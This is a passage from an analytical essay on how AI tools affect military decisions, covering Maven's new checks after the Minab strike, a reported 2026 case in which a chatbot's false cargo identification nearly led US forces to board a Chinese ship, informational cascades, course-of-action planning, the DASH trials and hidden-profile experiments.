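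### What Palantir changed in Maven

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Some Centcom staff had wrongly believed they already had roughly this kind of check.

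How much the software helps will depend on what data it can read. Comparing a target's record with recent pictures and notes in other tools could have caught the error in Minab, but searching for contradictions within the record alone would have found none. "Some anomalies" is hard to judge without knowing how many targets the software examined and how many errors it missed. Testers could restore the mistakes in old records that analysts have since corrected, then count how many the software finds.

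If the new function works, staff may check less themselves. Before the strike, those who relied on Maven to catch stale data were mistaken about what it did, but now they will be partly right. Suppose people used to catch 60 per cent of wrong entries and the new function catches 70 per cent. If both keep checking and their misses are unrelated, only 12 per cent get through (0.4 × 0.3). If people stop checking, 30 per cent get through, which is still better than the 40 per cent they missed on their own but loses most of the possible gain. A display that lists what the software compared, with the date of each source, would at least show a reviewer what remains to be checked.

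## The Chinese ship, 2026: a chatbot's error in the form of an intelligence report

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had produced that claim, which was apparently false from the start, whereas the Minab record was probably accurate when made and went out of date over several years. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

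### What CNN's sources described

An analyst at a special operations command was looking into the ship's cargo manifest. The underlying intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The analyst asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot wrongly identified the material on board as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

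Military officials treated the report as ordinary intelligence and began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and they stopped the operation.

This account depends on anonymous sources, four of them according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the move to intercept the ship to all four, but attributes the most dramatic details, that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air, to only two. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

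Many news outlets repeated CNN's story within days, and some details changed. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* says the ship was taking the components to Iran, a destination that most other accounts do not give. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* describes the components as nuclear arms in its headline. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage, which is likely, but gives no clear source.

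The more important disagreement between the accounts is over whether the analyst or the software combined the sources. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot a mixture of public information and secret intercepted signals. Ynetnews reports that the software combined the two itself, using signals intelligence stored in government databases. An analyst who chose the material could at least have listed it for a reader, whereas one whose software fetched it may not have known what the identification was based on.

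The second version would also suggest that the chatbot was a government tool, since a public one should have no access to secret databases. But we may not be able to infer much about its reliability from that, because a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones.

### The official response

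Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not immediately respond. No published account contains an official confirmation or denial.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, their letter covers both the ship and the Minab strike. Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) adds that they want the inspectors to have unrestricted access to any similar cases not yet public. The senators cite public reports and write only of a "potential" AI hallucination (a false but plausible output), so their letter does not confirm CNN's story.

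The Chinese reaction came from academics. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University on the danger of putting speed before verification.

### How the report lost its provenance

A manifest often does not show what goods are for. Suppose this one listed strong aluminium tubes, which can be used in centrifuges for enriching uranium or in bicycle frames. A careful analyst would write down both uses and say what evidence would distinguish them. As far as anyone has reported, the chatbot gave one identification, and the analyst passed on only that. Commanders therefore first heard of the ship without the ordinary explanation, which was the main reason to leave the ship alone.

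The analyst's second use of AI, to put the finding into the form of an intelligence report, made the loss harder to notice. Ynetnews explains that military decision-makers are used to treating this format as reliable. They had some reason to, because anyone able to write such a report by hand had usually also learned to check sources, and the writing allowed time for doubts to come up. The format was therefore indirect evidence that someone had done the checking. It is now much weaker evidence, because software can produce the same format from an unchecked claim in seconds.

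Asking a chatbot to format a finding also does not test it. No one has reported whether the chatbot's first answer contained hedges or whether they survived the rewriting. The intelligence community has analytic standards for describing the quality of sources, but it is unclear whether or how this report described its own. According to TechRadar, it is not known which checks took place before the report reached the people planning the boarding, or whether the analyst realised that the identification was wrong.

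A person could have misread the manifest too, but AI seems to have produced the answer quickly and made it look professional. The analyst may have shown automation bias by accepting it, but the officials who read the report apparently did not know that a machine had identified the cargo. The Israeli commanders were in a similar position, because their reports did not separate algorithms' findings from those of human sources. The report on the ship needed a line such as "A chatbot identified this cargo from the manifest; no specialist has confirmed it."

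### How a group can settle on the wrong answer

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of what happens when people pass on conclusions without the evidence behind them. In the model, people take turns choosing between two answers. Each has a piece of private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. Even if everyone reasons perfectly, the group can get stuck on the wrong answer. The economists called this an informational cascade.

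Suppose a line of officers must each judge whether a cargo is nuclear or ordinary. Both are equally likely at the start, and each officer's private evidence is right 70 per cent of the time.

1. The first officer has nothing else to go on, so she follows her own evidence.
2. The second officer can work out the first one's evidence from her choice. If his own evidence agrees, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin.
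3. If the first two chose the same answer, the third officer follows them even when her own evidence points the other way. Her evidence cancels out the first officer's, and the second officer's choice still counts for a little, because he was more likely to agree if his evidence did.
4. The fourth officer knows that the third would have agreed whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was and does the same, as does everyone after him.

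If the first two officers disagree, their evidence must have conflicted. It cancels out, so the third officer decides as if she were the first.

The chance of each result for the first two officers is:

both right: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595

both wrong: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

one of each: 1 − 0.595 − 0.195 = 0.21

In each bracket, the first number is the chance that the second officer's evidence agrees with the first officer's choice. The second is the chance that it conflicts but the coin makes him agree anyway. Since a disagreement only restarts the process with the same odds, the share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is

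0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.247,

or about 25 per cent. After ten officers, the chance that no cascade has begun is 0.21⁵, or about one in 2,400. From then on, adding officers does almost nothing, because nobody's private evidence affects what anybody else can see.

If the officers instead put all their evidence on the table and went with the majority, each extra officer would help.

| Number of officers | Last officer wrong, if they choose in turn | Majority wrong, if they pool their evidence |
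|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 26% | 22% |
| 5 | 25% | 16% |
| 11 | 25% | 8% |
| 21 | 25% | 3% |

The officers in both columns have equally good evidence. If a commander hears ten of them agree one after another, the odds that they are right are only about 3 to 1 (0.595 divided by 0.195), because the last eight added no evidence. If the ten had reached the same answer without seeing each other's choices, the odds would be about 4,800 to 1.

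A cascade is easy to break because it rests on so little evidence. An officer whose own source is right 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4 to 1, which outweigh the 3 to 1 from everyone before her. If she tells the others how good her source is, they may change their minds too.

### Where the model fits the ship

The people who received the report saw its conclusion but not the evidence behind it, which is the central condition of the model. Once some of them began preparing to board the ship, others could have taken the preparations as a sign that the intelligence was good. One close look then reversed the whole effort, as one would expect if the agreement rested on a single weak claim.

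A cascade can also start with the first person if later people believe that she is much better informed than they are. The report's format could have started one this way. Suppose an officer starts from even odds, and a source that is right 70 per cent of the time indicates that the cargo is ordinary. If he believes that reports in the standard format are right 90 per cent of the time, he should still put the chance of a nuclear cargo at 79 per cent. If he knows that the claim is a chatbot's unchecked identification and expects those to be right 60 per cent of the time, he should put it at 39 per cent and lean towards an ordinary cargo instead.

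The public record is too thin to take the comparison much further. In the cascade model, later people set aside their private evidence, but nobody has described an officer who knew something about the cargo and kept it to himself. Perhaps nobody after the analyst had any evidence. If so, people passed along a single claim without a cascade, and pooling evidence would not have helped.

To prevent a cascade, a commander can ask people for their evidence before they hear what others think. That would not help if everyone relied on the same claim, as the flood staff relied on a single survey. Someone would then have to get new evidence, for instance by showing the manifest to a specialist in nuclear materials.

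Aircrews and boarding parties also follow orders, so their preparations do not show that they had weighed the intelligence and agreed with it. No one outside the government knows how many officials read the report, or in what order. The 25 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how likely the military was to be wrong about this ship.

### Did a safeguard work, or was it luck?

Officials prevented the boarding by re-examining the intelligence, but nobody has explained why they did so. If American forces always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, a safeguard worked, though very late. But if someone happened to notice an odd phrase in the report, the outcome was mostly luck.

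One success doesn't show how reliable the check is, since a check that caught only one such error in five would still have had a 20 per cent chance of catching this one. Public cases are also unrepresentative, because CNN is unlikely to hear of an error that an editor corrects in the first hour and can't report one that nobody finds. One source told CNN that such hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but none of the published accounts gives a number.

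A third possibility is that officials looked again because the ship was Chinese and boarding it could have led to a clash with a nuclear power. Such a check would be sensible, but it would catch errors mainly in the most alarming operations. The compound in Minab was one fixed site among more than a thousand targets, so an error there could more easily go through without a second look.

It is also unclear whether this was premature convergence. The serious alternative, that the ship carried an ordinary cargo, was obvious, and officials evidently had time to examine it, because they did so before the boarding. They may have had good reason to get aircraft and boarding parties ready before deciding whether to board, since the ship could have sailed out of reach while somebody checked the intelligence. They converged too early if they had already settled on boarding and looked again only by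 chance, but not if they had planned the check from the start and kept both options open until they knew more.

The case against the report itself is stronger. Adding a sentence on how the cargo had been identified would have delayed nobody, whatever the officials then chose to do. Several sources told CNN that AI puts pressure on analysts to produce and share intelligence faster, and that younger analysts are more inclined to trust it. Even rare failures matter because so many people use the technology. The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its GenAI.mil service within five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led to a false finding in a formal report, 20 million prompts would produce 20 such reports. The inspectors general would have to find out who asked for a closer look at the Chinese ship, and why, before they could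 learn how many of those reports a late check would catch.

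## Courses of action written by staffs and by AI

The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship had one claim to consider and no rival explanation. The US Army tries to avoid that position when it plans an operation by having the staff prepare several courses of action, which are complete candidate plans from which the commander chooses. Software can now draft such plans in under a minute, so commanders need never run short of them. But commanders have a real choice only if the plans differ in substance, and even a large number of plans may not.

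### Seven steps and five tests

The Army calls its procedure the military decision-making process. Schmitt and Klein, in *A Recognitional Planning Model*, a 1999 critique of the process, list its seven steps:

1. Receipt of mission: an order arrives from a higher headquarters.
2. Mission analysis: the staff works out what the order requires and what stands in the way.
3. Course-of-action development: the staff drafts candidate plans.
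4. Course-of-action analysis: the staff plays each plan through against the enemy's likely moves, which soldiers call wargaming.
5. Course-of-action comparison: the staff weighs the plans against one another.
6. Course-of-action approval: the commander chooses a plan.
7. Orders production: the staff turns the chosen plan into orders.

Staffs typically draft three candidate plans, according to the National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998). The commander formally chooses one at the sixth step of the planning process, but the staff can lose an option earlier by reading the order too narrowly at the second step or by never drafting the option at the third.

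The process takes a lot of work. Mission analysis alone had 17 sub-steps in the version that Schmitt and Klein criticised. According to the Army handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process*, units with little planning time often omit steps. The U.S. Army has nevertheless kept the process. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), also from the Army, reports that it is still the primary process for division staffs, although they struggle with it.

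A course of action has to pass five tests, which the Marines also use. The definitions below come from the Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web*. The failing plans are invented examples for a brigade that must take a town across a river by dawn.

| Test | Meaning | A plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Accomplishes the task and purpose | The brigade crosses safely but reaches the town at noon |
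| Feasible | Works with the available time, space and resources | The plan needs three mobile bridges and the brigade has one |
| Acceptable | Is worth the cost | The brigade takes the town and loses half its soldiers |
| Distinguishable | Differs from the other plans | Same bridge and same attack, with two battalions in swapped order |
| Complete | Addresses all the tasks | No unit has the job of holding the bridge afterwards |

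A staff can apply four of these tests to one plan at a time, but it must compare plans to judge whether they are distinguishable. Brender (2025), a retired Army major who taught the process, writes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* that planners often struggle to make their plans substantively different.

Brender suggests that planners list the dangers to the mission before drafting anything, with more than one general way to counter each. For example, artillery might suppress enemy air defences, or a deception might draw their attention elsewhere. Plans built on these two methods differ in substance, unlike plans that fire the same guns from different hills, whose maps may still look quite different. The method is limited because every plan starts from the same list of dangers, so none will address a danger that nobody listed, such as a flood.

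### One plan and two throwaways

Brender writes that staffs have become used to producing "a directed COA [course of action] (with two throwaways)". They develop the plan the commander wants and add two that nobody intends to use. For a river crossing, the staff might develop an attack over the bridge, then add a swim across the widest stretch and a forty-mile march to the next crossing.

This set would easily pass the distinguishability test, because making a bad plan different from a good one is simple. The other four tests should exclude the throwaways, but the staff applies them itself and has good reason to be lenient, since it only needs a throwaway to look workable on a slide and then lose the comparison.

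A commander who told the staff which plan to prepare knows that she dropped the alternatives herself. If the staff instead guessed what she wanted and showed her three plans, she may believe that the three competed, when the staff had already filtered the options. This could mislead her more than a single plan would, because with a single plan she could see that nobody had prepared another.

A commander could check her staff's records for signs that it pairs its favourite course of action with weak rivals. If the rivals were strong enough to win one comparison in five, the favourite would win twenty in a row only about 1 per cent of the time (0.8²⁰). Such a run would suggest either that the rivals were weak or that the staff is very good at picking its favourite, and reading a few of the losing plans should show which.

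Brender rejects the usual excuse for throwaway plans, that the staff will discard two plans anyway, because a serious plan remains useful after it loses. It can become a branch plan, which the unit switches to if circumstances change, or a deception plan, which the enemy will find believable because it could have worked. A throwaway like the swim across the widest stretch could serve as neither. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a more recent handbook, also warns staffs against treating planning as a "check the box" exercise.

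### Fire commanders who compared nothing

Staffs may write throwaway plans because the requirement for several plans is wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein has made the best-known case for this view. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers in the mid-1980s. The officers had an average of 23 years' experience and described 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have done something else. They had expected to hear about hard choices between options, but the officers rarely thought they had made a decision at all.

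| How the officer settled on an action | Most incidents | Pumping-station fire |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and acted | 117 | 10 |
| Devised a new option | 7 | 4 |
| Deliberately compared options | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 134 | 22 |

Overall, the officers compared options at fewer than 12 per cent of these points. At more than 80 per cent, they recognised the situation as typical and knew the typical response. Klein and colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision. An experienced officer who recognises a kind of fire also knows what should happen next, so if he is surprised, he knows he has misread it. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, but the water had little effect. The house was also getting very hot and was strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out. The fire was in the basement, and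 the floor collapsed within a minute of his order.

The study does not show that a single option is generally enough. Klein and colleagues studied how officers decided but did not assess whether the decisions were right, though they noticed some errors of judgement. The researchers also had to find many of the alternatives themselves, including some that only a novice would consider, so many of the 156 decision points probably had no serious rival option. The officers made about 78 per cent of the decisions in under a minute. By the test for "premature", early agreement is sound when there is no plausible rival or no time, and many of these decisions probably met one of those conditions.

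The pumping-station fire is the most informative part of the data for military planners. It burned for almost a week, and the local firefighters had never seen anything like it. They compared options at 8 of 22 decision points, or 36 per cent, against 7 per cent elsewhere. Some of the difference may be because they mostly decided in groups. But the difference also suggests that even experts start comparing options when they have time and do not recognise the situation.

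### A planning model built on one leading option

Schmitt and Klein applied the idea to military staffs after years of watching command-post exercises. In their model, the commander identifies the mission and sketches a plan at the same time, perhaps with a few trusted advisers. The staff then checks the plan, turns it into tasks for each unit, wargames it against several possible enemy actions, and writes the orders. The commander can consider other plans, but only one at a time, and once the plan has done well enough in the wargame, nobody compares it with another plan.

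They argue that good planners recognise the preferred plan quickly, so making them produce several is artificial and does not improve the result. An early choice lets subordinate units begin preparing and leaves more time to work out the details. It also involves the commander, who is usually the most experienced planner. In earlier work by Klein, Schmitt and others, a commander produced better options than his staff in a fraction of the time.

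The wargaming part of the model improves on a lazy use of the Army's process. According to Schmitt and Klein, staffs usually play each of three plans against the enemy's most likely action. Playing one plan against three enemy actions takes about as much work, and the staff may learn more from it if two of the three plans were never serious options.

One of their observations worries me less as a flaw in the model than as a gap in its evidence.

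They never saw a wargame invalidate a plan. They infer that staffs had already rejected the flawed plans, but the staffs may equally have become attached to a plan by then and treated the wargame as a rehearsal. A procedure that relies on one plan needs a stage where that plan can fail.

### When one option is enough

Paul Nutt, a management researcher who studied several hundred decisions in companies, hospitals and public agencies, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Klein. He found that managers often committed early to a single idea and spent the remaining time defending it. These decisions failed more often than those where managers considered several options. Nutt judged success largely by whether the organisation put a decision into practice and kept to it.

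Nutt's evidence is a correlation, and an organisation that considers several options may also have more time, more money or less internal conflict. Still, the managers he studied were choosing things like equipment and new services, and they usually had time to consider another option. In that respect, a headquarters planning next month's operation is more like them than like an officer outside a burning house.

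In 2009 Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for visible cues to indicate what will happen and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

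Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. One officer in Klein's study sprayed a fire and looked for the white smoke that shows it is going out. After about 30 seconds without any, he began to doubt that he had found the source. By contrast, a brigade commander may have crossed a defended river only in exercises and may wait days to learn whether a plan was good. The enemy also tries to make the cues misleading. The commander may have excellent intuition about how fast her own units move but poor intuition about what the enemy will do.

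A single leading plan seems reasonable when the commander has often carried out the same kind of operation and received clear feedback, or when there is no time to prepare another. Otherwise the staff should prepare at least one serious alternative. One good alternative would be more useful than two that nobody would seriously consider, so a fixed requirement for three plans may be the wrong standard.

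### The Nellis trial

In September 2025 the US Air Force compared plans made by people with plans made by AI in a trial called DASH 3, held at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that six industry teams and one Air Force team brought software. American, Canadian and British personnel used it to work on problems such as moving aircraft to a new base or planning a long-range strike.

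| | AI tools | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 97% for the best tool | 48% |

The comparison sets the best tool's 97 per cent against 48 per cent for the people as a group. Henley does not give the other tools' results or the number of plans. The best of several scores tends to overstate how good that tool is. Suppose that seven tools each produced viable plans 90 per cent of the time and that judges looked at 30 plans from each. The chance that at least one tool would score 29 or 30, which is 97 per cent or better, is about three in four. Luck could not explain the whole gap between 97 and 48, but it could explain part of it.

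In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, described further limits. The company behind the best tool had put the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the human planners had to remember it under deliberate time pressure. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare, and one planner had only two years' training. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

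"Under a minute" therefore excludes the time spent preparing the data. In a war, the data would change every few hours, and someone would have to prepare them again each time. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, adds that the whole effort was a two-week sprint. Henley does not mention this, but *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the U.S. Air Force's account of the previous trial, DASH 2, says the developers had two weeks for that one.

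The result is still useful. The people had received the same briefing, and only about half of their plans were judged viable. A real staff might be in much the same position in an unfamiliar emergency, and a tool that accounts for every fuel limit would help. The trial supports the claim that AI can plan quickly and avoid certain mistakes when the data are ready. A fairer comparison would give both sides the raw briefing, or give the people the cleaned data as well.

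### Ten viable plans that fail together

War on the Rocks describes viability as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. Like four of the Army's five tests, the viability test applies to one plan at a time, so judges could find every plan in a set viable even if the plans were nearly identical.

Suppose that software writes ten plans for the brigade at the river. They use different roads, start times and orders of march, but all of them cross by the same bridge, because the briefing lists it as strong enough for tanks. There is an 80 per cent chance that this is true. If it is, each plan still has a 10 per cent chance of failing for some reason of its own. With n such plans, the chance that at least one works is

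0.8 × (1 − 0.1ⁿ).

The result cannot rise above 0.8, however many plans the software adds. Now suppose a staff officer proposes crossing by ferry, which has a 50 per cent chance of working whether or not the bridge holds.

| Plans prepared | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| One bridge plan | 72% |
| Two bridge plans | 79% |
| Ten bridge plans | 80% |
| One bridge plan and one ferry plan | 86% |
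| Ten bridge plans and one ferry plan | 90% |

Having both a bridge plan and the ferry plan gives a better chance of success than having ten variants of the bridge plan. But the ferry plan alone has a 50 per cent chance, against 72 for any single bridge plan, so a tool that ranked the plans by their individual chances would put it last. If the screen showed only the top three, the commander would never see it. The ferry plan also helps only if the brigade can still switch to it, so someone has to find the ferries before the first tank reaches a broken bridge.

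A staff can test whether its plans depend on the same assumption without estimating any probabilities. It lists the assumptions behind each plan, crosses out one at a time and counts the plans that still work. If all ten plans assume that the bridge can carry tanks, crossing out that assumption leaves none. The hard part is noticing an assumption that nobody listed because everybody took it for granted.

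DASH 2 provides some evidence that plans written by software fail together. In one case, according to the U.S. Air Force, a single change to an algorithm would have cut the share of invalid recommendations from 30 per cent to less than 10. More than two-thirds of the bad recommendations therefore had the same cause. Developers could find and correct this software fault. A false item in the briefing would be harder to find, because the judges would probably rely on the same briefing.

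Every plan can omit the same factor, such as weather. The simulation in DASH 3 did not fully include weather, so people had to add airfield closures and delays by hand. An enemy could also cause a shared error on purpose. War on the Rocks warns that decoys and false signals can corrupt what a headquarters sees without anyone tampering with its software. Every plan based on that information would then contain the same error.

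### From COA-GPT to Agent Network

Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory introduced COA-GPT in 2024. It used a large language model to write courses of action within seconds from a description of the mission and the terrain, and a commander could ask for changes in ordinary language. Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II.

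Because a game has fixed rules, it makes plans easy to measure, but it is a poor way to discover what the planners left out. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, uses COA-GPT as his case study. He recalls Tolstoy's comparison of war with chess, in which the player can see the whole board, and the American count of enemy dead in Vietnam, an easily charted figure that units inflated to please their superiors. Viability scores could have a similar but milder effect. Developers who know that judges reward viable plans and do not measure variety have a reason to build tools that produce safe variants.

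COA-GPT has changed since 2024 and is still experimental. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), soldiers tried it in a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Leaders could draw on a shared map to show the software what they wanted. The laboratory plans to study how such tools change the work of a planning staff.

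The Pentagon had by then launched a larger programme, Agent Network, which it announced in June 2026 in the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Three regional commands are partners in the programme, which builds partly on Palantir's work behind Maven, the system that staff used before the Minab strike. MeriTalk reports that the programme will support operational planning as well as targeting. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) notes continuing concerns about how the department will govern such agents.

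The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That assurance covers approval, but option filtering happens earlier, when the agents turn a mass of findings into a few clear options. In its announcement, the department does not say how many options commanders will get, how much the options will differ, or whether a commander can see what the agents left out.

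### More plans, or more versions of one plan

Ohlund argues that software keeps options open. His example, reported by Henley, is a bomber that could approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and its own need for refuelling, reconnaissance or cyber support. Software can work out many such combinations before a staff finishes its first. It could also suggest methods the staff does not know well, such as electronic jamming. It is not motivated to please the commander, and with its help a serious third plan takes so little work that the staff loses its main excuse for offering throwaway plans.

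These are good reasons to expect a wider choice, but the choice in the bomber example is still limited because every plan sends a bomber. The flight paths differ in ways that matter to the crew, and a commander should see them. She may also want to know whether she could block a road or wait a day instead, which more flight paths would not show.

Generating many plans brings back the need for a filter. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At one minute per plan, a commander would need five hours to read the plans for a single problem. A filter that simply picks the highest-scoring plans may well show her three versions of the same one. A better filter would show the best plan, then the best plan that does not rely on the same main assumption, and so on. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some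 of the plans in DASH 2 would not have worked.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Building on a draft is sensible, but if every planner starts from the same one, their finished plans may share its assumptions. Laboratory experiments have measured the variety of ideas in teams that use AI, whereas Henley mentions "diverse strategies" in DASH 3 without measuring them. The Air Force could measure that variety by mixing plans from people and software, hiding which are which, and asking experienced planners to sort them by their central idea. If 300 software plans contained four ideas and the plans of three human teams contained five, the people would have offered the wider choice.

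So far, the evidence shows that software can increase the number of plans and, with good data, the share that are viable, but not that it offers more distinct alternatives. Much probably depends on what the staff asks for. If the staff asks for ten good plans, the software can return ten variations of one idea. It has to find a different idea if the staff asks for a plan that still works without a bridge the others rely on.

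Someone also has to judge the answer. War on the Rocks proposes shrinking headquarters mainly by cutting the people who produce information, while keeping the experts who can challenge it. But officers become such experts partly by making plans and finding out what was wrong with them. If software does most of the drafting, they will get less of the practice that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for sound intuition.

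### When staffs answer different questions

AI can also divide staffs. In a scenario from a Modern War Institute essay, an adversary closes the sea around an important island chain for three days. The regional American commander could contest the closure, show a presence without entering the zone, or stay outside it and apply pressure elsewhere. The staffs have to agree on the political aims and the acceptable risk of escalation before anyone compares these options. If they skip this and ask an AI system for the best course of action, its answer may reflect one service's assumptions.

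A naval staff's software might treat the task as keeping merchant ships moving and recommend escorts, while an air staff's software treats it as deterring an invasion and recommends patrols. The commander would then have two distinct plans, but they would address different problems, so she would learn little by comparing their scores. The essay offers an argument and an invented scenario but no data on how often this happens. The argument is plausible because separate staffs already work with different doctrine and measures of success, and faster software gives them less time to notice that they have defined the task differently.

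The naval and air staffs may disagree about what they are trying to achieve while each also converges prematurely, with ten versions of its own plan and no serious rival to it. Asking both for more plans would solve neither problem. The essay suggests using AI to bring out the assumptions on which teams differ, and a list of assumptions beside each plan would do this. If the two staffs' lists contradict each other on the aim, they need to settle that before the commander compares plans. If all ten of one staff's plans depend on the same port staying open, that staff needs a plan that works without it.

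## Experiments with teams and with panels of AI advisers

A staff can list only the assumptions and facts that someone mentions, and groups tend to leave out what only one member knows. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information about the candidates, about four in five groups chose the one with the strongest record. In other groups, the four members together had all the information, but each had read only part of it, including only some of the strongest candidate's merits. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose him. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can see which option is best only by pooling what they know.

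Suppose three officers are choosing between a bridge and a ferry. Four points favour the bridge, and all three officers know all four. Six points favour the ferry, but each officer knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each officer therefore counts four points to two for the bridge, although the full count is six to four for the ferry.

Talking it over may not help, and Stasser and Titus later used simple probability to explain why. If each officer mentions any point he knows with probability 0.4, a point that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78, compared with 0.4 for a point that only one knows. On average the group hears 3.1 points for the bridge and 2.4 for the ferry. If the discussion lasts long enough to raise each officer's probability to 0.8, the group hears more points for the ferry (4.8) than for the bridge (4.0). A short meeting can therefore produce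 the wrong answer even if everyone is honest and nobody wants to please anyone.

Hearing the points is not always enough either. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile experiments found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. *Quality of group decisions by board members* summarises their work as showing that groups tend to stay with the option most members preferred before the discussion. In the example, the officers all prefer the same option at first, but their agreement is not independent because their preferences all rest on the same four points.

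Software that reads everyone's notes could help by listing the facts that only one person wrote down. A summary tool that gives the most space to the most common points would make the problem worse.

### Early and late access to an AI assistant

An AI assistant can also suggest options that no member of the team had thought of. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, tested whether the timing of those suggestions matters. They randomly assigned 148 teams of three students at a Chinese university to five schedules of access to the language model DeepSeek V3.2. Each team had 40 minutes to combine two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory, into one or more new products. Teams spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 checking the result. Members could talk only through a chat window, and only the member who asked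 the assistant a question saw its answer. Four experts rated the proposals without knowing which schedule each team had followed.

| Access to the assistant | Distinct ideas before selection | Proposals submitted | Average creativity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| During search only | 19.8 | 2.9 | 4.88 |
| Throughout | 12.5 | 2.5 | 4.87 |
| During selection only | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.52 |
| None | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.39 |

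Teams with the assistant during search wrote down five times as many ideas as teams without it, discarded most of them and submitted better proposals. This contradicts the simple claim that using AI early narrows a team's choice. Access throughout also did no harm. Ratings, built mainly from scales of 1 to 7, differed by 0.36 points between early and late access (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.65). The difference remained statistically significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers had planned in advance, but not after the strictest corrections they tried.

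Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to choosing from a larger pool of ideas. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the best two of four ideas are on average 0.66 standard deviations better than a typical idea, and the best two of twenty are 1.64 better. From the spread in the ratings, they calculated that this difference equalled 0.46 points, close to the 0.49 they observed between early access and no AI. The calculation assumes that teams always picked the best ideas, that the AI's ideas were as good as their own, and that each idea varied independently. Twenty versions of one idea would help much less, as with the ten plans that all used the same bridge.

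Although their pool of ideas was larger, teams with early access wrote down only 1.3 ideas of their own on average, compared with 3.9 for teams without AI. The assistant supplied the rest of the pool. If it never suggests a certain kind of product, these teams are less likely to think of that product on their own. The experiment counted distinct ideas in the members' written drafts, so it did not capture ideas they had but did not write down.

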